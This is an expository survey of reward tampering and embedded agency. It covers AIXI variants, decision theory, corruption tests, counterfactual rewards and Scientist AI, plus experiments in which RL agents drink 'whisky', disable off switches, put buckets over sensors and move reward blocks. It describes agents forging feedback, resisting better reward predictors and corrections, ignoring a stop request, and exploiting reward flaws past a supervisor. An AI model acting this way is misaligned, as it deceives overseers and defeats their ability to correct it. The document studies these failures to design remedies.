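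Action-observation grounding holds by definition for the idealised agent, so the agent never plans to use new sensors or limbs as its own. But it could use its original arm to build a machine that acts by itself, because in its model that machine would be part of the environment.

A practical agent searches using physical hardware, and nothing guarantees the search will stay within the intended channels. Everitt and Hutter cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an automated search for a radio controller found a solution outside the limits its designers intended.

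An agent's computation can itself affect the environment. In a game devised by Nate Soares, each agent is offered one prize from a box of ten. An agent could crack the box open and take all ten, but this would require so much computation that its hardware would heat up. A thermometer in the box would detect the heat and cause the prizes to be destroyed. Soares argued that AIXI could not predict this, because it does not model itself as running on a machine. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controlled its own computations would learn their effects from experience.

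Wyeth prefers the example of a robot that cleans a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning a radioactive room is worth 1 if the robot acts as planned and 0 otherwise, radiation spoils half of its attempts, and a safe job elsewhere is worth 0.6. If the robot plans as AIXI does and its memory records only what it did, not what it intended, it will choose the radioactive room every time. It expects to earn 1 because it assumes it will carry out its plan, but it earns 0.5 on average.

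Wyeth and Hutter designed a patch, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. The agent recalculates what it intended to do at each past step, so it can treat any difference from what it actually did as a fact about its environment. A more general approach is to have the agent predict its own actions.

### Joint AIXI

AIXI is harder to compute than any of its candidate environments, so none of them can contain AIXI itself. If the world does contain AIXI, the agent's prior therefore gives the true hypothesis no weight. A Bayesian agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities if its prior gives the true hypothesis positive weight, called a "grain of truth", but may not converge otherwise.

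Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to include the agent. Their joint AIXI applies a universal distribution to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, as if a single program might generate both the actions and the observations. It then uses the conditional probability

ξ(eₜ | history, aₜ)

as its model of the environment, and plans the best policy for that model. Each candidate's weight now depends on how well it predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations.

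Wyeth and Hutter test this in a simple environment where the reward always equals the agent's latest action, 0 or 1. They prove that on some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero, whereas the probability ordinary AIXI assigns stays above a fixed positive number.

No program can generate a sequence of actions that causes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's own actions also come from outside its candidate class, but they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. They also show that joint AIXI can learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes, if it rescales its forecasts so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to one. They doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance.

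### Agents that can model themselves

A reflective oracle solves the grain-of-truth problem by enlarging the class of candidates. In computing theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that can answer questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a program outputs 1 with probability above one half. A program could query the oracle about itself and then output the opposite of the answer, which would make either fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly one half.

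Fallenstein and colleagues used reflective oracles in 2015 to define reflective AIXI, whose candidate worlds include some that contain agents like itself. It can plan over an unlimited horizon, and its forecasts converge if the true world is among its candidates. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent approach, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle with guesses that eventually settle. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own software.

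Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its later actions instead of planning them. It has one mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be following. It estimates the expected reward of each possible next action by assuming that it will then behave as the second mixture predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Over time, it learns to predict its own improvements on this behaviour, so looking one step ahead can gradually become equivalent to looking many steps ahead.

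Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under two strong assumptions. The first is that the agent's own policy is among its candidate policies, which a reflective oracle can ensure. The second is that the agent does not underestimate its later performance much more after an unfamiliar action than after a familiar one. Wyeth objects that the second assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion", and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that it fails for mixtures that use AIXI's kind of prior.

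Wyeth illustrates the difficulty with an agent on an island. It can stay, or jump into the sea and then either swim to a better island or sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the better island 1 and sinking 0. An agent that plans both steps jumps and swims. Self-AIXI jumps only if it assigns a probability above one half to swimming once it is in the water. Otherwise it stays, and never finds out that it would have swum. The time-consistency proof assumes that the agent can plan any later action in advance, so it does not cover Self-AIXI. In the radioactive room, however, the same doubt about its own later actions would be justified.

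Kim and Lee remove the second assumption by making Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time. If the agent has a grain of truth, its expected reward eventually comes within a small margin of the best achievable from its current situation, and the margin depends on how often it acts at random. However, an agent that drowns while acting at random still meets this standard, because no policy could help it any more.

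*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the agent a single mixture over "universes", each of which generates both its actions and its observations. As in joint AIXI, an action can be evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent will defect, since defecting earns it 1 more whatever the other does. An embedded agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability c values cooperation at 2c and defection at c + 3(1 − c), so it cooperates if c is above 3/4.

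The paper constructs agents of this type that have a grain of truth, so their forecasts converge along the path they actually take. With a reflective oracle, these agents can plan over an unlimited horizon. The paper also introduces an oracle that answers questions about the agent's own forecasts, but with this one agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. If an agent looks further and further ahead over time and its calculation errors shrink to zero, it comes to act almost optimally by its own beliefs.

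Those beliefs may still be dogmatic, like the prior that can trap AIXI. The paper proves that any deterministic policy looks optimal under some beliefs of this kind. An embedded agent might even treat departing from its habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

Treating actions as evidence also undermines a step in the proof of Theorem 27 that assumes the choice of policy does not change the probability of any reward function. Suppose the household robot rarely forges answers, but believes that in universes where it does forge one, the owner wants tea with probability 0.7. Forging the answer and making tea then looks worth 0.7, while asking is still worth about 0.6. The robot therefore has a direct incentive to forge the answer, even though forging does not affect what the owner wants.

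### When others predict the agent's policy

Other people or programs may be able to predict what an embedded agent would do, and act on the prediction. Vladimir Nesov described one such problem, called counterfactual mugging, in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent 10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails.

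| Policy on tails | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 | −100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, the best policy is to pay. After tails, an agent that updates its beliefs knows that it will not receive the 10,000, so it refuses. If it foresaw its refusal, it would give up anything less than 4,950 before the toss for a device that forced it to pay. The predictor does not need to be very accurate. If it is right about either policy with probability q, paying is better before the toss whenever q is above 0.505.

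The time-consistency proof assumes that changing what the agent would do after one history does not affect the rest of the plan. This assumption fails here because the predictor pays 10,000 on heads only if the agent would pay 100 on tails. Replacing "pay" with "refuse" after tails lowers the plan's value from 4,950 to zero, since the chance of tails is still one half but the chance of receiving 10,000 falls from one half to zero. The proof would count only the 100 saved with probability 1/2 and put the new value at 5,000. The standard theory cannot represent such a predictor, because its environments respond only to the agent's history and next action, not to what the agent would have done after a different history.

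Treating actions as evidence does not help in counterfactual mugging. The agent has already seen tails, so paying cannot be evidence of a gain that makes up for the lost 100. When the agent plays against its copy, by contrast, its choice is evidence about the copy's choice, which it has not yet observed.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent chooses the policy that is best by its initial beliefs, taking into account how others respond to that policy. It then follows the policy without reconsidering. The agent can still respond to evidence, but it also still cares about outcomes that the evidence has ruled out, so it pays the 100. When nobody predicts its policy and the other premises of the consistency proof hold, this policy remains optimal for an agent that updates.

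The obvious objection is that after tails, the agent gives up 100 and gets nothing in return. A defender can reply that agents with this policy do better on average over many tosses. But whether the policy is a good one depends heavily on the agent's initial beliefs about which predictors exist. Suppose a predictor who, on heads, rewards agents that would refuse to pay is just as likely as one who rewards agents that would pay. Then the possible gains cancel out and only the cost of paying remains. The agent may never meet either predictor, so it may have little evidence about how likely each one is.

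The "coin" could also be a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. The agent would then need probabilities for claims it could prove or disprove by calculation. Wyeth expects a proper treatment to draw on much of computational complexity theory, and says the best current proposals outperform every fast heuristic but take exponential time themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* raises a related problem for functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would have happened if its deterministic algorithm had given a different output. Nobody has yet defined such questions precisely.

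Updateless choice can also conflict with learning what people want. Suppose a supplier asks the household robot to make coffee even if the robot's owner turns out to want tea. If the owner wants coffee, the supplier will add a gift worth 0.5, but only if it predicts that the robot would have made coffee had the owner wanted tea. Before the robot asks its owner, agreeing is worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.8, while refusing is worth 0.6. An updateless robot therefore agrees, and it makes coffee even if its owner then says "tea".

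## Building the agent from a separate planner and reward predictor

Because an integrated Bayesian agent takes so much computation, engineers usually split the work between a planner and a separate reward predictor. Each can be its own neural network, and Everitt and Hutter point out that "essentially any RL algorithm" can then serve as the planner.

Using a separate planner and reward predictor is convenient, but the agent loses the guarantee of Theorem 27 because the planner forecasts the feedback data using beliefs ξ, while the predictor interprets the data using its own beliefs ξ̂.

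Suppose the household robot has the credulous predictor, which treats every message as true. If the robot forges the answer "tea", the planner gives that message probability 1. The predictor gives it probability 0.2, because its model assumes that the message will come from the owner. When the message arrives, the predictor becomes certain that the owner wants tea. Both modules have followed Bayes' rule. The predictor's later belief in tea averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 under its own forecast but 1 under the planner's, and the planner can exploit this gap.

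The planner must forge more messages to mislead a more sceptical predictor. If the predictor assumes that each message is only 60 per cent accurate, one forged "tea" raises its belief from 0.2 to 0.27, and ten raise it to 0.94. Everitt and Hutter expect many practical predictors to have this weakness. A predictor may penalise the first attempts at corruption, but enough attempts could still corrupt it, and the later rewards could outweigh the penalties.

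Many off-the-shelf planners would have this incentive by default. A model-free agent learns from the rewards it receives, and each reward comes from a predictor that has been updated on the feedback so far. Everitt and Hutter therefore compare such an agent to one with a dynamic reward function, the kind that made forging attractive to the robot.

The gap may also widen over time. Everitt and Hutter warn that a self-improving agent will probably improve its planner but not its predictor. In one of their hypothetical examples, a predictor has learned from books that happiness is good but cannot tell a real smile from a fake one, so the agent persuades its supervisor to have a smile painted on their face.

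An agent that protects its goal would resist even a better predictor. Forging "tea" is worth 1 to the robot under the credulous predictor. If someone installed a predictor that detects forgeries, the robot would ask its owner instead, which is worth only 0.6 under the credulous predictor. A self-corruption aware robot would therefore give up almost 0.4 to prevent the upgrade.

### Testing plans for corruption

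Everitt and Hutter's first repair keeps the two modules but restricts the plans that the planner may consider. For each candidate reward function R, the planner compares two quantities:

- the predictor's present belief, ξ̂(R | history);
- its expected later belief, Σ ξ(future | history, do(π)) · ξ̂(R | history, future), summed over possible futures.

The planner may use policy π only if, for every R, the probability it expects the predictor to assign to R later equals the probability the predictor assigns now. This condition applies Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics to an agent with two modules. In an integrated agent, the planner and predictor share one distribution (ξ̂ = ξ), so every policy satisfies the condition.

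In the tea example, forging the answer raises the belief in tea from 0.2 to 1, so it fails the test. Asking raises the belief to 1 with probability 0.2 or lowers it to 0 with probability 0.8, so the average stays at 0.2 and asking passes. The test also rejects a plan to delete the test first and forge the answer afterwards, because an aware planner forecasts what its later selves will do.

The test becomes unreliable when the planner and predictor have different beliefs about the facts. Suppose the planner has seen the owner buy tea and gives tea a probability of 0.6, while the predictor reads only messages and still gives it 0.2. The planner expects an honest answer to move the predictor's belief to 0.6 on average, so the test forbids asking and allows blocking. If the robot could not block the answer, it would have no permitted plan, because asking and forging would both fail the test.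 Everitt and Hutter suggest instead comparing the expected later belief with what it would be under a default policy, which here is to ask.

| What the robot does | Expected later belief in tea | Equals the present belief (0.2)? | Equals the belief under the default (0.6)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| Blocks the answer | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Forges "tea" | 1 | No | No |

Of the three options, only asking passes the comparison with a default. But tossing a coin to decide whether to forge "tea" or block the answer would also pass, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The robot values this policy at 0.7 and asking at 0.8, so it would still ask unless asking carried a penalty of more than 0.1.

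Random forgery can pass the original test too. In the earlier case, both modules give tea a probability of 0.2. If the robot can forge either answer, it can forge "tea" and make tea with probability 0.2, and otherwise forge "coffee" and make coffee. The predictor's belief in tea still averages 0.2, so this policy passes. The robot values it at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as asking. Its true expected value is 0.36, because the robot chooses the drink independently of what the owner wants. If the robot made the same random drinks but blocked the answer, it would value that policy at 0.36. The two policies differ only in their data, so the robot still has a direct data corruption incentive.

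Theorem 28, which says that corruption tests remove this incentive, therefore relies on a stricter test. The expected later belief must equal the present one for every possible sequence of actions and observations, not just on average across them. The agent's value for a policy is

V(π) = Σ ξ(ao | π) · [Σ ξ(d | ao, π) · ξ̂(R | d)] · R(ao),

where the inner sum is over the data d and the outer sum is over ao and R. The stricter test makes the bracket equal to the predictor's present belief in R. The data then drop out, and the agent gives the same value to any two policies that differ only in their data.

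The stricter test rejects random forgery, because whenever the robot makes tea, the predictor is certain that the owner wants it. But it rejects asking and obeying for the same reason. An aware robot that knows it would act on an answer therefore has to block the answer, and earns 0.4. The looser test lets the robot learn but leaves the forgery loophole open, and the stricter test closes it by forbidding plans that use what the robot learns.

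Everitt and Hutter say that corruption tests keep the agent time-consistent. However, the consistency proof requires that the agent can plan in advance the same continuations it can choose later, and repeating the test may change which ones are allowed. The random forgery passes the test before the robot draws its random number, but fails once the robot knows which answer it is about to forge. Everitt and Hutter also note that both modules must be Bayesian reasoners, so it is unclear whether this design is any easier to build than an integrated agent.

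### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried a similar idea in a simpler setting. The agent takes one action, reaches a state s and receives one reward r. A person with an unknown utility function sends the reward, but the state may include a tampered sensor that changes it. The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B predicts which state an action will lead to and which reward the agent will observe there. C is a distribution over possible utility functions, and it implies how likely each reward would be if the sensor did not change it.

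In value reinforcement learning, the agent uses its reward as evidence about the utility function and tries to maximise expected utility. On its own, this is the same as maximising the reward signal. After the agent observes a reward of r, it keeps only the utility functions that assign r to the current state, so its expected utility is r.

Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only "consistency-preserving" actions. For every state such an action might lead to, the two sets of beliefs must agree about every reward:

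B(r | s) = C(r | s).

Under this condition, the agent's expected later belief in a utility function u equals its present one:

Σ B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = Σ C(u) · C(r | s, u) = C(u), summed over all r.

By their Theorem 14, the value of a permitted action is then Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over states and utility functions. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with that reward.

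For example, a chess agent can either reach a neutral position, which is certainly worth 0, or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1. Without the restriction, the agent would lose on purpose and fix its sensor at +1, which would convince it that losing was good. The restriction forbids this because the probability of a +1 reward is 1 under B but only 1/3 under C. Losing without tampering with the sensor has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

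The theorem assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor is accurate, that at least one action is permitted, and that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The third assumption matters because the restriction cannot detect every kind of tampering. If the two views of losing were equally likely, a sensor that swapped +1 and −1 would pass the test, and the agent would learn the wrong view. Everitt and Hutter argue that an agent with no incentive to tamper will rarely do so, since tampering takes effort, but someone else could still tamper with the agent's sensor.

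They also tested the design in a toy model with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensors. One sensor was honest, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always showed −3, and one always showed +3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. The restricted agent always chose a permitted action, and under most settings only states with the honest sensor were permitted.

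To run the experiment, Everitt and Hutter had to make B and C agree. They started from two states they knew to be honest. In each state, the probability of a reward under B must equal the total probability under C of the utility functions that assign that reward, which gives a set of linear equations for C. Two well-chosen states were enough for ten utility functions and seven possible rewards. The designer of a larger system would also need some states known to be honest, and a class of utility functions rich enough to fit B's forecasts.

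The 2016 result covers only one action and one reward. The agent acts before its evidence arrives, so the restriction doesn't need to distinguish plans that use honest evidence from plans that use forged evidence. Distinguishing them becomes a problem for the stricter test when there is more than one step.

### Judging by data the agent did not collect

Everitt and Hutter's second repair leaves the choice of plans open but changes the data that the predictor uses. With a counterfactual reward function, the agent scores its plans using the feedback it would have received under a fixed default policy:

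score(ao) = Σ ξ(d̃ | actual history, do(default policy)) · RP(ao | d̃), summed over the data d̃ that the default policy might have produced.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a reward function written in an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever function someone writes there an hour from now can write its own function instead. If it must maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, it can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note is not evidence of what the person would have written.

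Suppose the robot's default policy is to ask. If it asks, it learns what the owner would have said and makes the right drink, which is worth 0.6. If it blocks or forges the answer, it still thinks the owner would have said "coffee" with probability 0.8, so it makes coffee, which is worth 0.4. The predictor doesn't need to get better at detecting forgeries, because the robot never gives it a forged message.

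An agent with this kind of reward function has no direct data corruption incentive, whether or not it is self-corruption aware (Theorem 29). The proof again relies on the planner using the same beliefs, ξ, both to forecast the actual data and to infer from them what the default policy would have produced. Averaged over the actual data, these inferences equal the planner's present beliefs, so the actual data drop out of the calculation. The predictor need not be Bayesian. The agent is also time-consistent, because its scoring rule never changes.

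However, the theorem does not require a sensible default policy.

| Default policy | Value of asking | Value of blocking | Value of forging "tea" | True expected value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Block the answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4, since the robot makes coffee |
| Forge "tea" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2, since the robot makes tea |

The robot has no direct incentive to corrupt its data in any of the three rows, but only the first default makes it useful to the owner.

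Armstrong and colleagues also trained a counterfactual agent in their gridworld, whose default policy was to walk to the mother. It learned the better route in each of the three cases where the ordinary agent went wrong. The setup favoured this agent, because the experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct and the default policy was to ask her.

Everitt and colleagues (2021) identify an advantage of counterfactual agents over direct learners. A direct learner relies on a likelihood that its designer supplies, whereas a counterfactual agent only has to predict how people would have updated the implemented function. It can learn this from experience, as long as people respond the same way in the actual and hypothetical cases. Under assumptions like those for direct learning, the only reason it could have to influence the implemented function is to make that function more informative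 about its hypothetical counterpart.

The design also requires extra computation, because the agent has to simulate a second history and run the predictor on it, in principle at every step. And the agent can't benefit from questions the default policy would not have asked. If the default policy asks only about tea and coffee, the robot can't learn whether the owner takes sugar. Everitt and Hutter suggest a default that explores widely, such as a knowledge-seeking or random policy.

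A counterfactual agent may also ignore a genuine correction. Suppose the default policy is to ask and then wait quietly. The robot starts a noisy coffee grinder, and the owner tells it to stop because a baby is asleep. The default policy would have led to no noise and no complaint, so the robot may disregard the complaint. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which means the choice of default policy is itself a safety question.

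### One machine for people who disagree

Separate beliefs can also come from the people an agent serves. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties with different beliefs and utility functions who build one machine to act for both. They want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Each party uses its own beliefs to judge how good a policy is for it.

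The obvious design gives each party a fixed weight and maximises the weighted sum of their expected utilities. Critch proves that this is not generally Pareto optimal when the parties' beliefs differ. By Theorem 8, the machine must choose each action to maximise

w₁ · P₁(observations | do(actions)) · E₁[u₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations | do(actions)) · E₂[u₂].

Each party's expectation uses that party's own beliefs. The factors P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the machine's observations so far under the first and second party's beliefs. The machine therefore gives more and more priority to the party whose beliefs have better predicted those observations.

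In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to a guaranteed half.

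A robot with fixed equal weights would not carry out this plan. Once it saw a red cake, it would value giving everything to Alice at 0.5 × 30 = 15 and splitting the cake at 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so it would split it. This is time inconsistency, because before the robot looked, both parties expected to do better with the bet. Under Critch's rule, the weights after a red cake are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake as planned.

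The proof turns the two parties into a single Bayesian agent. An imaginary coin decides both how the world works and whose utility function is correct, and the agent learns about the coin from its observations. Critch notes that this links facts to values in a way neither party believes in. The same could happen by accident in an integrated Bayesian agent. If its prior pairs each theory of the world with a different reward function, a theory's successful forecasts will shift the agent's goal toward the paired reward function, even when those forecasts have no bearing on what people want.

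The theorem does not determine which starting weights are fair. A machine that ignores Bob completely is also Pareto optimal. Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is unrealistic if one of them has information that the other lacks. They might also misreport their beliefs to gain influence, a problem Critch leaves open.

### Scientist AI

A more radical separation gives the learning module no goal. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They accept the argument that a capable reward maximiser would tamper with its reward, and conclude that the safest AI is not an agent. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes Scientist AI's two main parts. A Bayesian world model forms hypotheses and estimates their probabilities from evidence. An inference machine uses these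 to answer questions, giving several possible answers and a probability for each.

People could use the system to check actions proposed by a separate agent. A safety rule can have several plausible interpretations, so the 2025 paper suggests blocking an action if it is too likely to violate any of them. In the tea example, forging "tea" and then making it has an 80% chance of giving the owner the wrong drink. A check that allowed at most a 50% chance of a wrong drink would block this plan.

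Later work focuses on training the predictor so that it does not acquire goals. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop the system, argues that training an assistant to please people makes it care about the consequences of its outputs. "Consequence-invariant" training is meant to prevent this by making the score for a prediction independent of what the prediction causes. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that this removes the predictor's incentive to manipulate people or gain influence. In an overview for LawZero, Damiano Fornasiere, Oliver Richardson and colleagues argue that even very deep understanding can be separated from any preference about what happens.

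The training data also separate claims from facts. If a company states that its product is safe, the system records that the company said so and separately estimates whether the product is safe. The credulous predictor doesn't make this distinction. It should record that a message reading "tea" arrived, then infer what this implies about the owner. To infer correctly, it would also have to take into account that the robot could have forged the message.

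*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes separate formal cases for the predictor's accuracy and its safety, and derives a bound for safety. LawZero describes this as an argument about one risk, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. The argument depends on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, occasional honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Bengio adds in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. This is reassuring only if training does not favour them, so safety still depends mostly on the training method.

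LawZero is now researching agents based on the predictor. If such an agent's planner took all its probabilities from the predictor, it would use the same beliefs to forecast and to interpret feedback. If it also maximised expected true reward and met the other premises of Theorem 27, it would have no direct data corruption incentive. A planner with its own beliefs, however, could search for plans that the predictor wrongly rated as safe, much as a modular agent searches for data that mislead its reward predictor. *AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent controls.

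### The designs compared

The table compares the designs that learn a reward function while acting. The agents are self-corruption aware unless marked otherwise, and their discounting is time-consistent. The last column applies when the planner and predictor both start with a probability of 0.2 for tea.

| Design | Time-consistent? | Preserves its utility function? | Free of a direct data corruption incentive? | Choice in the tea example |
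|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary reward function | No | Yes, by preventing further learning | Not proved | Blocks the answer |
| Stationary reward function, unaware | No | No | Yes (Theorem 26) | Indifferent |
| Dynamic reward function, credulous predictor | Yes | Yes | No | Forges "tea" |
| Dynamic reward function, integrated Bayesian predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes (Theorem 27) | Asks |
| Dynamic reward function, looser corruption test | Not guaranteed | Yes | No | Asks, but is indifferent to random forgery if it can forge both answers |
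| Dynamic reward function, stricter corruption test | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes (Theorem 28) | Blocks the answer |
| Counterfactual reward function, default of asking | Yes | Yes | Yes (Theorem 29) | Asks |

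## What trained systems do

The agents in the theorems have explicit beliefs and use them to plan. Engineers usually train reinforcement-learning systems by adjusting a table of numbers or a neural network to increase the reward the system earns, without specifying its beliefs or goals. How far the theorems apply to such a system depends on what its training produces.

### What the learning rule assumes about later actions

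Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the discounted reward the agent will get if it takes a in s. Sarsa, another standard method, stores the same kind of table. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r, arrives in state s′ and then takes action a′. Each method moves Q(s, a) a little way towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, b) over all actions b);
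- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′).

Q-learning calculates its target as if the agent will take the best action next, even if the agent does something else. A Q-learning agent therefore tends to behave like a self-corruption unaware agent, which plans as if nothing will change its later choices. Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes, so a Sarsa agent behaves more like a self-corruption aware one. Researchers call Sarsa "on-policy" because it learns the value of the policy it is following, and Q-learning "off-policy" because it learns about the best policy while following another.

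*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests this difference in one of its small environments. An agent crosses a grid to reach gold, which gives a reward of 50. On the way it can drink whisky for a reward of 5, but will then act at random most of the time. Suppose a sober agent needs six steps to reach the gold and a drunk one needs sixty. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the gold is worth about 47 and drinking first is worth about 32. Q-learning would value drinking at about 52, because this value is calculated as if the agent will walk straight to the gold afterwards.

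In the experiment, Rainbow, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, drank the whisky, while the same program with Sarsa's learning rule avoided it. Rainbow also quickly learned to avoid the whisky when each update used three steps of real experience instead of one, so small details of the algorithm mattered.

The whisky impairs the agent's actions but does not change its goal, so this is a test of awareness rather than utility preservation. The agent also starts every episode sober, which gives it many chances to learn from getting drunk, whereas an agent that overwrote its own goal might not get a second chance. An ideal aware agent would foresee the harm without trying the whisky.

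Researchers still use this test, now with language models. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the agent reads a description of the grid that calls the whisky an "item" worth 5 and omits its effect, so the agent has to discover the danger itself. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also uses this environment.

### When something changes the agent's actions

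The on-policy/off-policy explanation turned out to be wrong. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied environments where the action taken may differ from the one the agent's policy specified, for example because a supervisor intervenes or a motor fails. Sarsa then has two natural versions, both on-policy. Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action that takes place, while Virtual Sarsa learns from a next action sampled afresh from the agent's policy.

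Langlois and Everitt proved that Virtual Sarsa and Q-learning converge to the values that would be correct if nothing ever changed the agent's actions, provided every action continues to occur in every state. Empirical Sarsa does not always converge. When it does, it accounts for changes to later actions but not to the current one. They also considered evolution strategies, which try many policies and favour those that earn the most reward. This method accounts for every change that affects total reward.

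One experiment compared the four algorithms in an environment where the agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 per cent of the time. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either place. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets −3.

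| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward, ignoring discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 runs. An agent that always chose reality and completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the best, because their attempts to exploit the flaw make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

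In a smaller version of the whisky test, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, but in another test they left alone an off switch that they could disable. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The ideal agents face the same trade-off, because awareness protects an agent from harm and also makes it resist correction.

A designer can sometimes avoid the trade-off. If the program records the action the agent chose instead of the random one it took, Q-learning treats drunkenness as a feature of the world and learns to avoid the whisky. The designer can still have the agent ignore the off switch. But the designer has to know in advance which changes the agent should avoid and which it should accept.

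### Feedback that the agent can tamper with

*AI Safety Gridworlds* also includes a simple delusion box. The agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make every plant look watered by putting a bucket over its head. Rainbow and the on-policy algorithm A2C both learned to use the bucket.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) presents a three-dimensional environment in which physical objects determine the agent's feedback. The agent collects apples, and the distance between two blocks in the room represents the reward. Moving either block changes the feedback the agent receives. Moving the "offset" block corrupts the feedback for one step, and moving the "base" block corrupts it from then on.

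An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and ignored the blocks. A third agent received advice about the long-term value of each action and always acted to maximise the next piece of advice. It collected apples until it came near a block, then picked the block up.

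*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a remedy in this environment. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that takes its long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise the next score. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only about the action it asked about.

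For example, suppose the household robot can either make tea, which its owner scores at 1, or move a block, which its owner scores at 0. Moving the block also adds 10 to whatever score the robot receives. If the robot always receives feedback on what it has just done, it sees 1 for making tea and 10 for moving the block. Now suppose it tosses one coin to choose which action to take and another to choose which action to ask about. It moves the block half the time whichever action it asks about, so it sees an average of 1 + 5 = 6 when it asks about tea and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about the block. The corruption adds 5 to both averages, so the robot learns to make tea.

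Uesato and colleagues proved this in general for corruption that adds the same amount to the feedback on every possible question. For a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly, the expected update is the same as it would be without corruption. They then tested several agents on a task where small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a door was worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

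| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
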